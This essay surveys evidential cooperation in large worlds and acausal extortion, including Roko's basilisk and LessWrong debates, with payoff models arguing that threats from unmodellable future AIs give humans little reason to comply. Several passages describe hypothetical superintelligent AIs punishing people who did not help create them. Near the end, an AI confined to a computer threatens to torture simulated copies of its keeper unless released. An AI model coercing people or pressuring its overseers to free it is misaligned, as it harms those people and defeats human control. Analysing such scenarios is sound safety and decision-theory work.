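In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applied superrationality to agents with different values. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason about these problems as we do but want different things. Taking their values into account gives us evidence that they take ours into account.

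In Oesterheld's proposal, the agents we help need not be the ones who help us. We might help some who can do nothing for us, because this makes it more likely that others who can help us will reason the same way. Nobody has to check whether we helped. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what the others value, and that in practice we should promote moral pluralism and moral reflection. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the idea lists work up to 2025, but says the topic is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

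Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the proposal as a bargaining problem. Each agent has a type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and has only probabilities for the types of the others. Treutlein assumes that an agent's total value is the sum of what happens in each place, which excludes anyone who cares about average happiness. When there are very many agents, what she does at home hardly affects her total. A compromise then benefits her when

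(share of agents with other values) × (gain from each) > (share with her values) × (loss from each).

The right-hand side is there because agents who share her values will also compromise if they reason as she does.

Suppose three quarters of the other agents share her values and one quarter hold a rival set. As in the earlier exchange of favours, giving sets back an agent's own goal by 1 and advances the rival goal by 10. If everyone chooses as she does, then for each other agent, on average, her goal gains 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from rivals who give and loses 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from agents who share her values and give, so she should give.

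Treutlein also lets some agents decide independently of her. Their behaviour is the same whatever she does, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If they are equally common in both groups, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and she should still give. Weak correlation is therefore much less of a problem than in a game with one partner, unless its strength differs between the two groups. If half of the agents with her values decide as she does, she should give only if more than 15% of the agents with the rival values also do. She may reasonably doubt that so many do if people with very different values also tend to reason differently.

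She therefore has to estimate how common each set of values is, what agents with those values could do for her, and how much their choices vary with hers. She doesn't have to identify any of these agents or predict what a particular one will do.

### Partners who may not exist

Armstrong's series on acausal trade concerns agents who aren't sure that a partner exists. He found a "double decrease", in which the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the probability that a partner exists. Treutlein reproduces this in a case with two sets of values, where all agents have equal resources and the value an agent produces for a goal is the square root of the resources it spends on that goal.

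Let *h* be each agent's probability that any other agent holds the rival values. When *h* is 1/2, everyone splits their resources equally. Each goal then receives 0.707 from every agent, where before it received 1 from half of them, so the gain is 0.707/0.5 − 1, or 41%. When *h* is smaller, each agent gives less to the rival goal and also expects fewer agents to be giving to its own. The gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources. Treutlein's formulas give the following results, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case:

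| *h* | Share of resources given, square-root case | Gain from trade, square-root case | Gain from trade, logarithmic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Doubt about whether partners exist does not rule out trade in either case. But with square-root returns and *h* at 1/10, the gain is so small that the effort of working out the trade could easily outweigh it.

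### Choosing one deal among many

Even agents who are sure they reason alike may have several deals to choose from. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit either spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. If either spends *x* units on Bob's goal, that is worth √(2*x*) to him. Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16, and many deals would be better for both.

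Oesterheld suggested that everyone maximise the same sum of utility functions, after rescaling them so that, for instance, each has the same variance. Treutlein agrees that everyone has to use the same weights, since otherwise some possible gains will usually go unused. But rescaling by variance can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. In one of his examples, a player has to give up 1 so that the other gains 3, and gets nothing in return.

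Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, for payoffs of 11.31 and 3.84. It is the only solution that satisfies a few simple axioms, so Treutlein thinks similar reasoners might settle on it as a Schelling point. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to asymmetric games differently, by repeatedly discarding outcomes that don't improve on what the players can guarantee themselves. Only mutual cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in some games no outcome does.

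Similarity alone does not favour any of these rules. Treutlein uses Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about how everyone's choices vary together in which no agent expects to do better by acting differently. Treutlein proves that any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without cooperation can be such an equilibrium.

Alice and Bob may still lose little if they choose different deals. Suppose they reason alike, each picking their own best deal among those that leave the other no worse off. Alice spends 1.25 units on Bob's goal, and Bob spends 2.5 on it himself. Their payoffs are 11.25 and 3.82, only slightly below the Nash solution, because each gift is useful whatever the other person gives. They could lose much more on a project that is worth nothing unless both contribute the right amount.

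With many parties, a subgroup may also do better by making its own deal. Treutlein proves that with additive values, there is always some compromise that no subgroup has reason to leave. This result assumes that a subgroup that leaves expects the others to respond by choosing whichever of their own efficient outcomes is worst for it. In some cases, though, every such compromise leaves someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

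### Whether the agent can avoid modelling anyone

Treutlein sees no principled distinction between cooperation based on similarity and acausal trade by mutual simulation. An exact copy in the same situation will do whatever the agent does, but most of the agents in a large universe would be only similar to her, and their situations would differ from hers. To find out what her choice indicates about theirs, she has to ask what reasoning like hers would recommend in those other situations, while they ask the same about her. She can't settle the probabilities of their choices before making her own, because how she would respond to the others affects what they will do. She therefore needs a rough model of how agents like her reason, even though she doesn't need a model of any particular partner.

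Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, gave this as one of his reasons for doubting that the idea has practical implications for humans. Treutlein thinks people may be able to cooperate in this way, whereas trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. He also argues that we can sensibly form beliefs about what our choices indicate even before anyone has solved the problem.

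## The case that threats from an agent you cannot model give no reason to comply

A distant party that threatens an agent cannot show her that it is serious, and she cannot ask what it wants. If she also has no model of it, she cannot tell whether it would punish a refusal or is bluffing. Yudkowsky argues that the threatener then gains nothing by punishing her, so she has no reason to comply.

### What makes a threat binding

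*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis on a website about risks of large-scale suffering, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The main outcomes are these:

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays and Alice does not press | $11,000 | $9,000 |
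| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button only loses Alice $500. If he is sure that she will see this, he should refuse, even though she could gain $1,000 from the threat and the button would cost him $10,000.

Suppose instead that he thinks Alice might press the button if he refuses but never if he pays. Paying leaves him with $9,000, so he should pay if the probability that she would press after a refusal is above 0.1. He has this reason to pay only because paying makes her less likely to press. If she would press half the time whatever he did, he would expect to keep $4,500 if he paid and $5,000 if he refused.

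A binding threat therefore has to meet two conditions. The threatener must have a reason to carry out the threat after the target has refused, and the fact that the threatener would do so must give the target a reason to comply.

Alice can give herself a reason to follow through. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a threat as a move in which a player visibly and irreversibly reduces some of her own payoffs. Alice might sign a contract to forfeit $600 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. Pressing it would then cost her less than not pressing it. But Bob has to know about the contract, because a secret one would not influence him and would leave Alice worse off whenever he refused. Schelling therefore holds that someone making a threat has to give evidence of the commitment as well as state it, just as someone can prove he has a loaded gun by showing it but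 not just by saying so.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threatener will find it hard to demonstrate commitment if it can act only in the distant future, long after the conflict is over. It can't, for example, carry out a small part of the threat in advance to show that it is serious.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat of this kind. He imagined a future superintelligent AI that would act on the values humanity would hold after ideal reflection, and that would want to exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who had known about risks to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. It would especially target people who had thought about this argument, because they had a better chance of mentally simulating the AI. He concluded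 that nobody should build an AI of this design. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the topic there for several years. Some outsiders took the ban as a sign that the site's users believed the argument. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, users generally rejected it at the time and have become more sceptical since. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* also reports that most did not accept it.

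The Alignment Forum entry reduces the argument to two agents who live at different times. The later one will do things the earlier one dislikes unless she leaves it a large sum of money. She knows its exact source code and is certain it will exist, so she knows what it will do if she refuses, even though it has sent her no message. If the later agent uses CDT, she can see from its code that it would not waste resources punishing a past decision. But if it uses LDT, it may reason that she effectively has a copy of its code in her head, so their decisions depend on each other, and it might then have a reason to carry out the threat. The example assumes she has the knowledge that makes this possible, but nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence.

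### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out his objections in a 2014 Reddit comment, which the LessWrong FAQ *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length. He begins with the CDT objection that by the time the AI exists, people have already either helped to create it or not, so punishing them uses resources without changing what they did.

He does not think this settles the matter, because he rejects CDT. Theories that allow two players to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma might also allow an agent to carry out a threat about the past. So he relies mainly on an objection that also applies under those theories.

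In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does best by defecting against someone who cooperates because they expect cooperation in return. Yudkowsky writes that the other player "must have some very strong knowledge about you" to be confident that this won't happen. Similarly, a threatener would most like its target to believe the threat and comply, without ever having to spend resources on punishment. Defecting here means not punishing anyone. The threatener has a reason to follow through only if the target could detect a bluff.

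Yudkowsky allows that two AIs with enough knowledge of each other might overcome this obstacle to cooperate. But he thinks no human, himself included, knows enough to become a target of such a threat, even by trying. People also have no motive to try. Both parties to a trade gain if each can verify what the other will do, but a target who acquires that ability only gives the threatener a reason to punish her.

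Yudkowsky and the FAQ both say that such threats do not work on humans. The FAQ adds that modelling an AI well enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it would take an enormous mind, and that vaguely imagining a future AI does not count. Yudkowsky also mentions obstacles that he chose not to describe, in case his reasoning had a flaw that someone could exploit. These undisclosed arguments may be good, but nobody else can assess them.

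### When punishing pays

A small model shows how much the threatener's decision depends on what the target can tell. It is only an illustration. Suppose that compliance is worth *g* to the threatener and that punishing costs it *k*. A punisher always follows through after a refusal, and a pretender never does. The target refuses a punisher with probability *r*. Let *d* be the amount by which being a real punisher raises the probability of compliance, so that the target complies with a punisher with probability 1 − *r* and with a pretender with probability 1 − *r* − *d*. Their expected gains are then

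punisher: (1 − *r*) × *g* − *r* × *k*

pretender: (1 − *r* − *d*) × *g*

and follow-through pays only if

*d* × *g* > *r* × *k*.

The right-hand side is the expected loss from carrying out threats that have failed. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* points out that a threatener who follows through after a refusal doesn't get what it wanted and also takes a loss from carrying out the punishment. A threat that succeeds avoids this loss because it doesn't have to be carried out. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, likewise observes that the power to hurt works best when its owner holds it in reserve.

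With Alice's figures, *g* is $1,000 and *k* is $500. Here are three possible cases:

| How often Bob complies with a pretender | How often Bob complies with a punisher | *d* | Pretender's expected gain | Punisher's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 0.9 | $0 | $850 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.25 | $250 | $250 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $500 | $250 |

In the top row, Bob can nearly always recognise a real commitment, perhaps because he watched Alice sign the contract. In the bottom row, he can't tell a real commitment from a pretended one. He pays half the time, so threatening him is profitable, but carrying out the threat reduces the profit. When *d* is zero, a punisher does worse than a pretender if the target might refuse. If the target never refused, they would do equally well, because the punisher would never have to punish.

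A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* doubted that the target needs such strong knowledge. Even if punishing people made compliance only slightly more likely, it might still be worthwhile to an AI that cared a great deal about coming into existence. In the model, a very small *d* is enough when *k* is tiny compared with *g*. Suppose the AI values compliance a million times as much as the resources it would use to punish, and nearly everyone refuses. Following through is then worthwhile if *d* is greater than about one in a million. The commenter is right that punishment might take few resources, so Yudkowsky's conclusion requires *d* to be zero or extremely close to it.

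But fear of the threat does not increase *d*. Someone who reads Roko's argument may be afraid and may even act on the fear, but she cannot tell from what she has read whether the future AI will be a pretender. Her fear therefore makes her more likely to comply by the same amount whether or not it is one.

A few people with unusual knowledge wouldn't change this for everyone else. Suppose one person in a million could tell a punisher from a pretender. A threatener that knew who she was might have a reason to punish her for refusing, but it would still gain nothing by punishing the others. It would have to treat all its targets alike only if it couldn't tell them apart, and then it would have a poor model of them.

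The threatener might also follow through to impress others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that this can make later threats more credible but can also make others less willing to cooperate, and its author expects the effect to be bad for the threatener in most cases. A benefit to the threatener's reputation would reduce *k* and could make it negative. However, Roko's AI was a "singleton", a single dominant power, so it would have few others to impress.

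### Whether a rough model is enough

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a forum post from April 2026, disputes the knowledge requirement. It concedes that LessWrong users generally agree that acausal extortion does not work on humans, but finds their reasons inconclusive. According to the post, a person needs to understand only the part of a superintelligence's mind that decides whether to punish her, and the argument for punishing is short enough for a human to follow.

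This is a serious objection, because Soares's Omicron could likewise forecast a choice of boxes from a small part of someone's mind. But a threatener has a motive to act differently from what a simple model predicts. A simple model of the AI might include only the argument that it should punish refusals because people will then comply. The AI can also notice that this person would behave the same way whether or not it punished her. Her model wrongly predicts punishment if it leaves out that step, but with the step included it predicts that the AI will save resources by not punishing her.

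The post considers a version of this reply, in which the AI goes through the argument for punishing in an isolated part of its mind and then ignores the conclusion. It answers that, under LDT, the same reasoning determines both what the person thinks is rational for the AI and what actually is. If the AI can discard the argument, then she must have been mistaken to find it sound. This may be true, but she would find the argument just as convincing if she were mistaken, so *d* would still be zero.

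The threatener may predict the target well enough to see that her choice doesn't depend on whether it would follow through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that when one party is much better at prediction, the worse predictor has the advantage, as in the game where the player who cannot predict names 9 of the 10 dollars. It finds no obvious solution when both parties can read each other's code. The target might refuse because the threatener will foresee her refusal, or the threatener might commit to its threat because the target will foresee the commitment.

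### Threats that do not reach the target

So far, the target has known what the threatener wanted. Schelling points out that a threat is useless if the threatener cannot communicate it to the target. A parent's threat to give a crying child something to cry about has no effect if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. A witness in custody may guess that someone will hurt him if he gives the wrong testimony, but the threat cannot make him give the right testimony if nobody can tell him what to say.

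Someone who imagines a distant threatener is in a position like the witness's. She can easily picture the punishment, but she doesn't know what would avert it. The threatener might want her money, her silence, or some act whose importance she could not guess. If it is in the distant future, she may not know whether it will exist.

Schelling wrote about people who can normally send each other messages, but a target who actually had the threatener's source code could learn its demand and commitment without one. People who cannot communicate may still coordinate on a Schelling point, but Schelling holds that this depends on shared associations, which only observational evidence can establish. A person has no such evidence about a distant intelligence.

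A threat can also fail because the threatener doesn't know what the target did. Schelling's example is the secret ballot. Voters must vote in secret and cannot prove how they voted, so any punishment would be unrelated to their votes. Both the voter and anyone who might threaten her know this, so the threat is useless. In acausal bargaining, a threatener that cannot observe the target would have to predict her choice. If its prediction were no better than chance, she would be equally likely to suffer whether she complied or refused. An AI that arises later on the same planet could do better by consulting records of what people did, but those people still would not know what it was going to want or whether it would follow through.

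A target who cannot receive a threat can still be harmed by it. Schelling notes that a threatener who wrongly believes a threat has arrived may carry it out, to the disadvantage of both sides. He therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to appear impassive, so that the rioters can see that no threats are getting through. An acausal threatener could make a similar mistake if it overestimated how well people could model it. But a target who doesn't know the demand cannot avoid the harm by complying, so this possibility gives her no reason to do anything in particular.

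### Rival threateners

A target can guess that a future AI will probably want to exist, whatever else it wants, and so might demand help with its creation. But different possible AIs could make opposite demands. A standard objection to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, is that some other god might punish that belief. Likewise, one AI might punish people for failing to help create it, while another might punish them for helping. If the two are equally likely to follow through and would do equal harm, complying reduces one risk and increases the other by the same amount, so the effort of complying is wasted.

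But the probabilities need not be equal. Let *a* be the probability that the target would suffer if she refused but not if she complied, and let *b* be the probability that she would suffer if she complied but not if she refused. If the harm is *H* and complying costs *c*, then complying is worthwhile when

(*a* − *b*) × *H* > *c*.

If the harm is a million times as bad as complying, *a* needs to exceed *b* by only a little more than one in a million to give a reason to comply. Ignorance about the threateners does not guarantee that the two probabilities are that close. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that they differ, because a powerful AI could arise on this planet within a few decades, whereas Pascal's rival gods are arbitrary inventions. The offsetting argument alone does not refute this.

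Still, the target would have to choose which future AI to help. The post credits a LessWrong user called Interstice with the point that many possible AIs would compete for people's help, and that each would have an incentive to punish those who helped another. Suppose that exactly one of ten equally likely AIs will arise. Some would punish anyone who had not helped them in particular, others would punish only people who had helped a rival, and the rest would punish nobody. Let *m* be the probability that the AI that arises is of the first kind and *u* the probability that it is of the second. If the target helps none of them, her risk is *m*. If she helps one at random, there is a nine in ten chance that it is the wrong one, so her risk is 0.9 × (*m* + *u*). Helping lowers her risk only if *m* is more than nine times *u*.

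These figures assume that the harm is always the same and that her help hardly affects which AI arises. Under these assumptions, complying could increase her risk even if Roko's kind of threat were several times as likely as its opposite. If there were no AIs of the second kind, though, helping an AI chosen at random would reduce her risk slightly.

Even when threateners don't make opposing demands, complying can be pointless if there are many of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls such a case a "threat auction" and tentatively doubts that it would work well for the threateners. Suppose that ten people each have a button like Alice's and each demand $1,000 from Bob. If he pays all ten, he has nothing left. If he pays nine, he has $1,000 left, which the tenth can destroy. If he refuses them all, he ends up with nothing at worst, and he keeps his $10,000 if nobody presses.

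The 2026 post replies that superintelligent AIs should be able to coordinate acausally and settle on one demand. They might, but the target would have to know which demand they chose. They might instead agree not to threaten anyone, as Critch's suggestion of shared norms about consent and boundaries implies. According to the post, such norms probably would not protect human beings, since people exclude other animals from their agreements. Nobody has good evidence about what such agents would agree on, or whether they would agree at all.

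The more basic problem with the post's reasoning is that *a* and *b* are the probabilities that an AI will exist and will treat the target differently depending on what she does, not just that it will exist. The post suggests that even a 0.1% probability of such an AI would justify acting. But an AI that would treat her the same way whatever she did adds nothing to either *a* or *b*. If she also cannot tell AIs that would punish her from those that only pretend they would, none of them has an incentive to carry out its threat in order to influence her. An agent might still punish people by mistake or for its own satisfaction, but she has no evidence about which acts it would punish. The case against complying therefore does not require the rival threats to cancel exactly.

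One can always imagine another threatener or a new variation on the argument. The FAQ *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user frightened by such ideas, and that explanations often lead only to questions about further edge cases. The FAQ's author suspects that in many of these cases anxiety sustains the worry more than the argument does. The FAQ recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and, if the worry persists, a therapist, who doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help. Its author also knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

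## The case that such threats can still work, and the replies

In January 2026, a LessWrong user asked for one clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion, a reason that would hold however much someone had already thought about it. The user found fault with most of the answers and ended up defending the view that such threats might work. That thread and some others on the site contain better arguments for complying than Roko's original post.

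### The parallel with Newcomb's problem

An agent who takes one box does not simulate the Predictor. She only needs to know its rule and its record. It may therefore seem unfair to require the target of a threat to simulate the threatener.

However, a threat reverses the roles. As the author of the January thread draws the comparison, the target is like the Predictor, though far from infallible, and the threatening AI is like the agent at the boxes:

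| Newcomb's problem | A threat |
|---|---|
| The Predictor forecasts how many boxes the agent will take | The target forecasts whether the AI would punish a refusal |
| The Predictor fills the opaque box if it expects one-boxing | The target complies if she expects punishment |
| The agent gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes | The AI saves resources by not punishing |

The AI can get compliance by predictably punishing refusals, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem can get the million by predictably taking one box. But the agent has this incentive only because the Predictor has a good model of her, so for the threat to work the same way, the target must have a good model of the AI.

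An older LessWrong exchange illustrates the difficulty with a human who fills the boxes for Omega, a superintelligence. The human reasons that Omega will follow the winning policy and take only the opaque box, so he puts money in both. Omega then takes both. More elaborate reasoning doesn't help, because the human cannot follow Omega's thinking to the end, and Omega can still take both boxes. If a predictor does no better than chance, no one, including Omega, has a reason to take only one box.

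### Proving a fact about the threatener

In the same exchange, one user said that the target would have to simulate the AI in her imagination, and that this is impossible. Another answered that she would only need to "prove a fact about their decision theory". The second user is right in principle, since two FairBots cooperate by proving things about each other without either running the other. People also play the ultimatum game without simulating each other. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The proposer only needs some idea of which offers people reject.

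The first user then asked whether the target would prove that an AI would punish her *if* it used a certain decision theory, or that the AI will in fact use that theory. She could perhaps prove the first just by thinking, but logic alone isn't enough for the second because it depends on how people build the AI.

In the January thread, the original poster expected a superintelligence to arrive at LDT because LDT agents do better. A commenter replied that an AI that starts with CDT has reason to change its decision theory only in part. It would benefit from becoming an agent that keeps acausal deals, since others might then predict that it will keep them. But under CDT, the change can influence only later predictions, so the AI would have no reason to start punishing people for refusals that came before it existed. The poster answered that the AI might have learned LDT before it became superintelligent,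 and the commenter pointed out that learning about a theory is different from adopting it. An AI could still follow LDT from the start, but the threat's target would need evidence that it will.

Her proof would also have to cover how well she can predict the AI. LDT recommends punishing her only if her decision depends on whether the AI would follow through, and that depends on how well she can predict it.

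The target also differs from the Predictor in Newcomb's problem, who has no stake in the outcome and follows a fixed rule. The target loses something whenever she complies, and she can choose her own rule, including one of refusing any demand she foresees.

Another example from the exchange shows how even a poor prediction can justify a deal. Omega is stranded in the desert and promises a driver $500 for a ride into town. The ride would cost the driver $5 in petrol and involve some unpleasant company, but even a 10% chance that Omega is honest makes it worth an expected $50. With a human passenger, the driver might get that 10% from the passenger's manner, because people are imperfect liars. Omega is a perfect liar, so the driver can't judge its honesty this way. Even if Omega turned itself into an agent that never lies, it would gain nothing, because it could not prove the change to the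 driver.

The parallel holds only in that a target does not strictly need a simulation. A proof or a good record of past behaviour would do instead, but nobody currently has either for a future superintelligence.

### How slight a dependence is enough

The case for complying is stronger when punishment is cheap. In the model from the last section, punishing refusals pays if *d* × *g* > *r* × *k*, where *d* is how much more likely the target is to comply with a real punisher than with a pretender. Suppose that compliance is worth 100 to the threatener, that punishing costs it 1, and that targets refuse a real punisher 90% of the time. The condition is then

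*d* × 100 > 0.9 × 1,

so *d* need only exceed 0.009. If targets comply with a punisher 10% of the time and with a pretender 9% of the time, the punisher's expected gain is 9.1 and the pretender's is 9.0.

A target can produce a difference this small with forecasts that are barely better than a coin toss. Suppose that she guesses whether the threat is real, and that her guess is right with probability *A* in either case. If she guesses that the threat is pretended, she refuses. If she guesses that it is real, she complies one time in five. The expected gains are then

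punisher: 0.2*A* × 100 − (1 − 0.2*A*) × 1 = 20.2*A* − 1

pretender: 0.2(1 − *A*) × 100 = 20 − 20*A*

and punishing pays when *A* is above about 0.522. A commenter in the January thread says that a target would have to do real mathematics, or think through a specific design for the AI, before it had any reason to follow through. With these payoffs that standard looks too high, because nobody needs a detailed model to be right 53 times in 100.

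But a target needs some evidence about the AI to do even slightly better than chance. Out of every 1,000 targets, at least nine more would have to comply when the threat is real than when it is pretended. Aaronson's program for guessing key presses got its advantage from the person's earlier presses, but nobody has watched a superintelligence decide whether to punish someone. A target's vague idea of one probably comes from a forum post, which frightens her equally whether or not the AI built later would carry out the threat.

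Reasoning might supply the difference instead. If the argument for punishing is sound, perhaps it will convince the AI and will also convince people slightly more often than an unsound argument would. This seems to me the most promising way to get a small *d* from a human being. But it is circular, because the argument is sound only if people's reactions to it depend on its soundness. It is consistent to suppose either that they do, which gives the AI a reason to punish, or that they don't, which gives it none. There is little evidence for the first possibility. Readers have disagreed about the argument since 2010, and their reactions seem to depend more on how anxious they are than on any insight into future AIs.

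Someone who had read the AI's design or knew its builders could easily be right more than 52% of the time. Another commenter in the January thread suggests that the popular form of the fear is really about other people, who might build an AI that punishes everyone who did not help. A target could predict those people without modelling the AI. If a group published such a plan and began to carry it out, the threat would be an ordinary one, made by people and enforced by a machine. The commenter thinks this unlikely, since the builders would have to agree to build this strange and menacing kind of AI rather than some other kind.

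### Very small probabilities

According to the January thread, someone asked Soares whether a superintelligence could make the chance that a person is worth punishing lower than one in 10^24. He answered, "Flatly: yes." The AI could plausibly be that confident, since it could examine the person's history and find that she had no way of detecting a bluff. But she cannot be that confident herself, because the chance that she has misunderstood decision theory is surely much greater than one in 10^24.

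If the possible harm has no upper limit, that remaining doubt might be enough for the threat to work. The user who proposed a proof in the older exchange also argued that with unbounded utility, any finite probability is enough to blackmail someone. The same problem arises in Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an unarmed mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward for his wallet. Pascal cannot rule out that the mugger has magic powers, and the reward is large enough to outweigh his doubt. But as with the rival gods in Pascal's wager, a being with such powers might equally intend to punish him for handing over the wallet, so tiny probabilities of unlimited harm do not favor complying with the threat over refusing.

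In the January thread, the original poster thought that the symmetry fails for AIs because people expect one to exist, and estimated that complying changes the risk by more than one in a thousand, perhaps more than one in a hundred. A commenter thought one in ten billion was more likely, give or take a factor of a hundred. The commenter's estimate assumes that several things must all happen, including that enough information about the person's brain survives to recreate her, that the AI finds this worth doing, and that nobody more powerful stops it. The poster replied that a rough copy would be enough. Neither had data to support their figures, which differ by a factor of ten million.

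### Copies of the target

Another LessWrong user accepted that people cannot model a superintelligence and put a less intelligent threatener in its place. The scenario goes as follows:

1. In another branch of the quantum multiverse, an alien controls an obedient superintelligent AI and has it simulate other branches.
2. In one simulation, the alien watches a person who is thinking about exactly this possibility.
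3. The alien decides that unless she does some act *X*, it will have the AI run a vast number of copies of her and torture them.
4. The copies' experiences match hers up to that point, so she cannot tell whether she is one of them, and she does *X* to be safe.

The number of copies could matter a great deal. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a million chance that such an alien exists, and that it would run a million copies of her. If she is a thirder about Sleeping Beauty, she counts one expected copy and one original, so her credence that she is a copy is 1/2. If she is a halfer, it is about one in a million. The scenario's author reasons like a thirder, arguing that enough copies can make up for the alien's branch having very little measure, which is the weight quantum theory gives it. A moderator replied that people should weight what happens to their various selves by measure, in which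 case what happens in a tiny part of reality is not very relevant.

A thirder also has to count the other simulations someone might run. One commenter in the January thread suggested that beings who like humans may run most simulations of us, since extorters would have better uses for their resources. Finding the right person is also a problem. Another forum commenter, writing about trade between distant civilisations, wondered whether anyone could tell one plausible human civilisation from another without simulating much of the multiverse from the Big Bang onwards.

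Even if the target thinks she is very likely a copy, she does not necessarily have a reason to do *X*. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation chooses before the Predictor fills the boxes, so its choice can affect what goes in them. The alien runs the copies in step 4 only because the person in step 2 has already refused, so if the target is one of those copies, it is too late for doing *X* to gain her anything under CDT. But she might instead be the simulated person the alien watches in step 2. Her choice would then determine whether the alien runs the copies, so a CDT agent who cared about them would have a reason to do *X* if the alien would follow through.

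The alien could therefore use the copies to harm someone whose world it cannot reach, and the simulation in step 2 to learn what she would do. But it still has to gain something by running the copies. It wants the original to do *X*, and she decides based on what she believes about the copies. She would believe the same if the alien ran none, so it gains nothing by running them. A less intelligent threatener would have the same problem, because she would not know more about it just because it was simpler. As one commenter observed, we know nothing about aliens, and even other humans are hard to predict.

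She also doesn't know what *X* is. Another commenter asked how it could be blackmail if the victim can't tell what the blackmailer wants. The scenario's author replied that one alien might want her to order chocolate ice cream, because a long chain of consequences would serve its purposes, while another might want her to order vanilla. The author concluded that she would be punished whatever she did, and that merely understanding the mechanism is therefore dangerous. But punishing her can't make her more likely to order chocolate if she doesn't know that the alien wants chocolate, so neither alien has a reason to run the copies.

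The commenter then posted a message in capital letters, supposedly from the simulators, telling the author to persuade a cryptocurrency billionaire to fund effective altruism. The author took this as ridicule, as almost anyone would. A real simulator stating its demand would have the same trouble being believed.

In a related thought experiment by Armstrong, an AI confined to a computer tells its keeper that it is simulating a million conscious copies of her and will torture them unless she lets it out. She at least knows what the AI wants and can question it. She still has to judge whether the copies exist and whether the AI would harm them after she refused, but the threat is causal, and the AI can offer her evidence.

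### Refusing as a policy

A target can also affect a threatener's incentives by being the kind of agent who refuses. One commenter in the January thread held that there is no objective answer to whether acausal extortion works, because people who act on imagined threats create the incentive to make them. Another compared complying to Danegeld, the money English kings paid to Viking raiders, which gave the raiders a reason to come back.

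Suppose that a threatener would get nothing without a threat. Committing itself to punish refusals is profitable only if

(1 − *r*) × *g* > *r* × *k*, that is, *r* < *g*/(*g* + *k*).

In the earlier example, where Alice would gain $1,000 from Bob's compliance and lose $500 by punishing him, Bob can make the threat unprofitable by refusing more than two thirds of the time. He does not need to know anything about Alice to do this, which is a considerable advantage for someone who cannot model distant agents. Alice must be able to predict him, so the policy is most effective against threateners who are good at prediction.

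But people are not perfectly resolute. One argument, made with the alien scenario, was that some of a person's many copies across the multiverse would always give in, so threatening her would always have a positive return. That ignores the cost of punishing the copies that refuse. When *g* is 100 and *k* is 1, the threat is profitable only if more than one copy in 101 gives in. But the threshold falls towards zero as punishment becomes cheaper, and a frightened person may give in too often to stay below it. The January author admitted that they might have to give in if the punishment were bad enough.

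A policy of refusal also fails to deter threateners who ignore it. Let *j* be the probability that Alice would commit to punishing refusal without considering whether Bob is likely to refuse. If Bob always refuses, only this kind of Alice threatens him, and he expects to lose *j* × $10,000. If he is known to pay, every kind of Alice threatens him, and he loses $1,000. Refusing is therefore better only when *j* is below 0.1. If the threatened harm were a million times the loss from complying, *j* would have to be below one in a million. A person who imagines a distant threatener doesn't face quite this choice, because she doesn't know how to comply.

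### Racing to commit

Alice might ignore Bob's policy deliberately, so that he cannot deter her by resolving to refuse. Bob might ignore her commitment for the same reason. Their payoffs, with Alice's first, are then as follows:

| | Bob pays if threatened | Bob refuses whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits herself to punishing | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000, $10,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

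Each wants to commit first and leave the other to adapt. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls such contests commitment races. Both parties are under pressure to commit before they have thought carefully, and if both do, they get the worst outcome in the table.

Agents with no causal contact have no shared clock, so neither can commit "first" in the ordinary sense. The January author feared that the AI had already committed first in "logical time", the order in which one conclusion depends on another. That would be true only if the target had worked out the AI's commitment and treated it as settled when she chose her own policy. A target who has only imagined the commitment has not done this, and she can still decide to refuse without first working out what the AI has decided.

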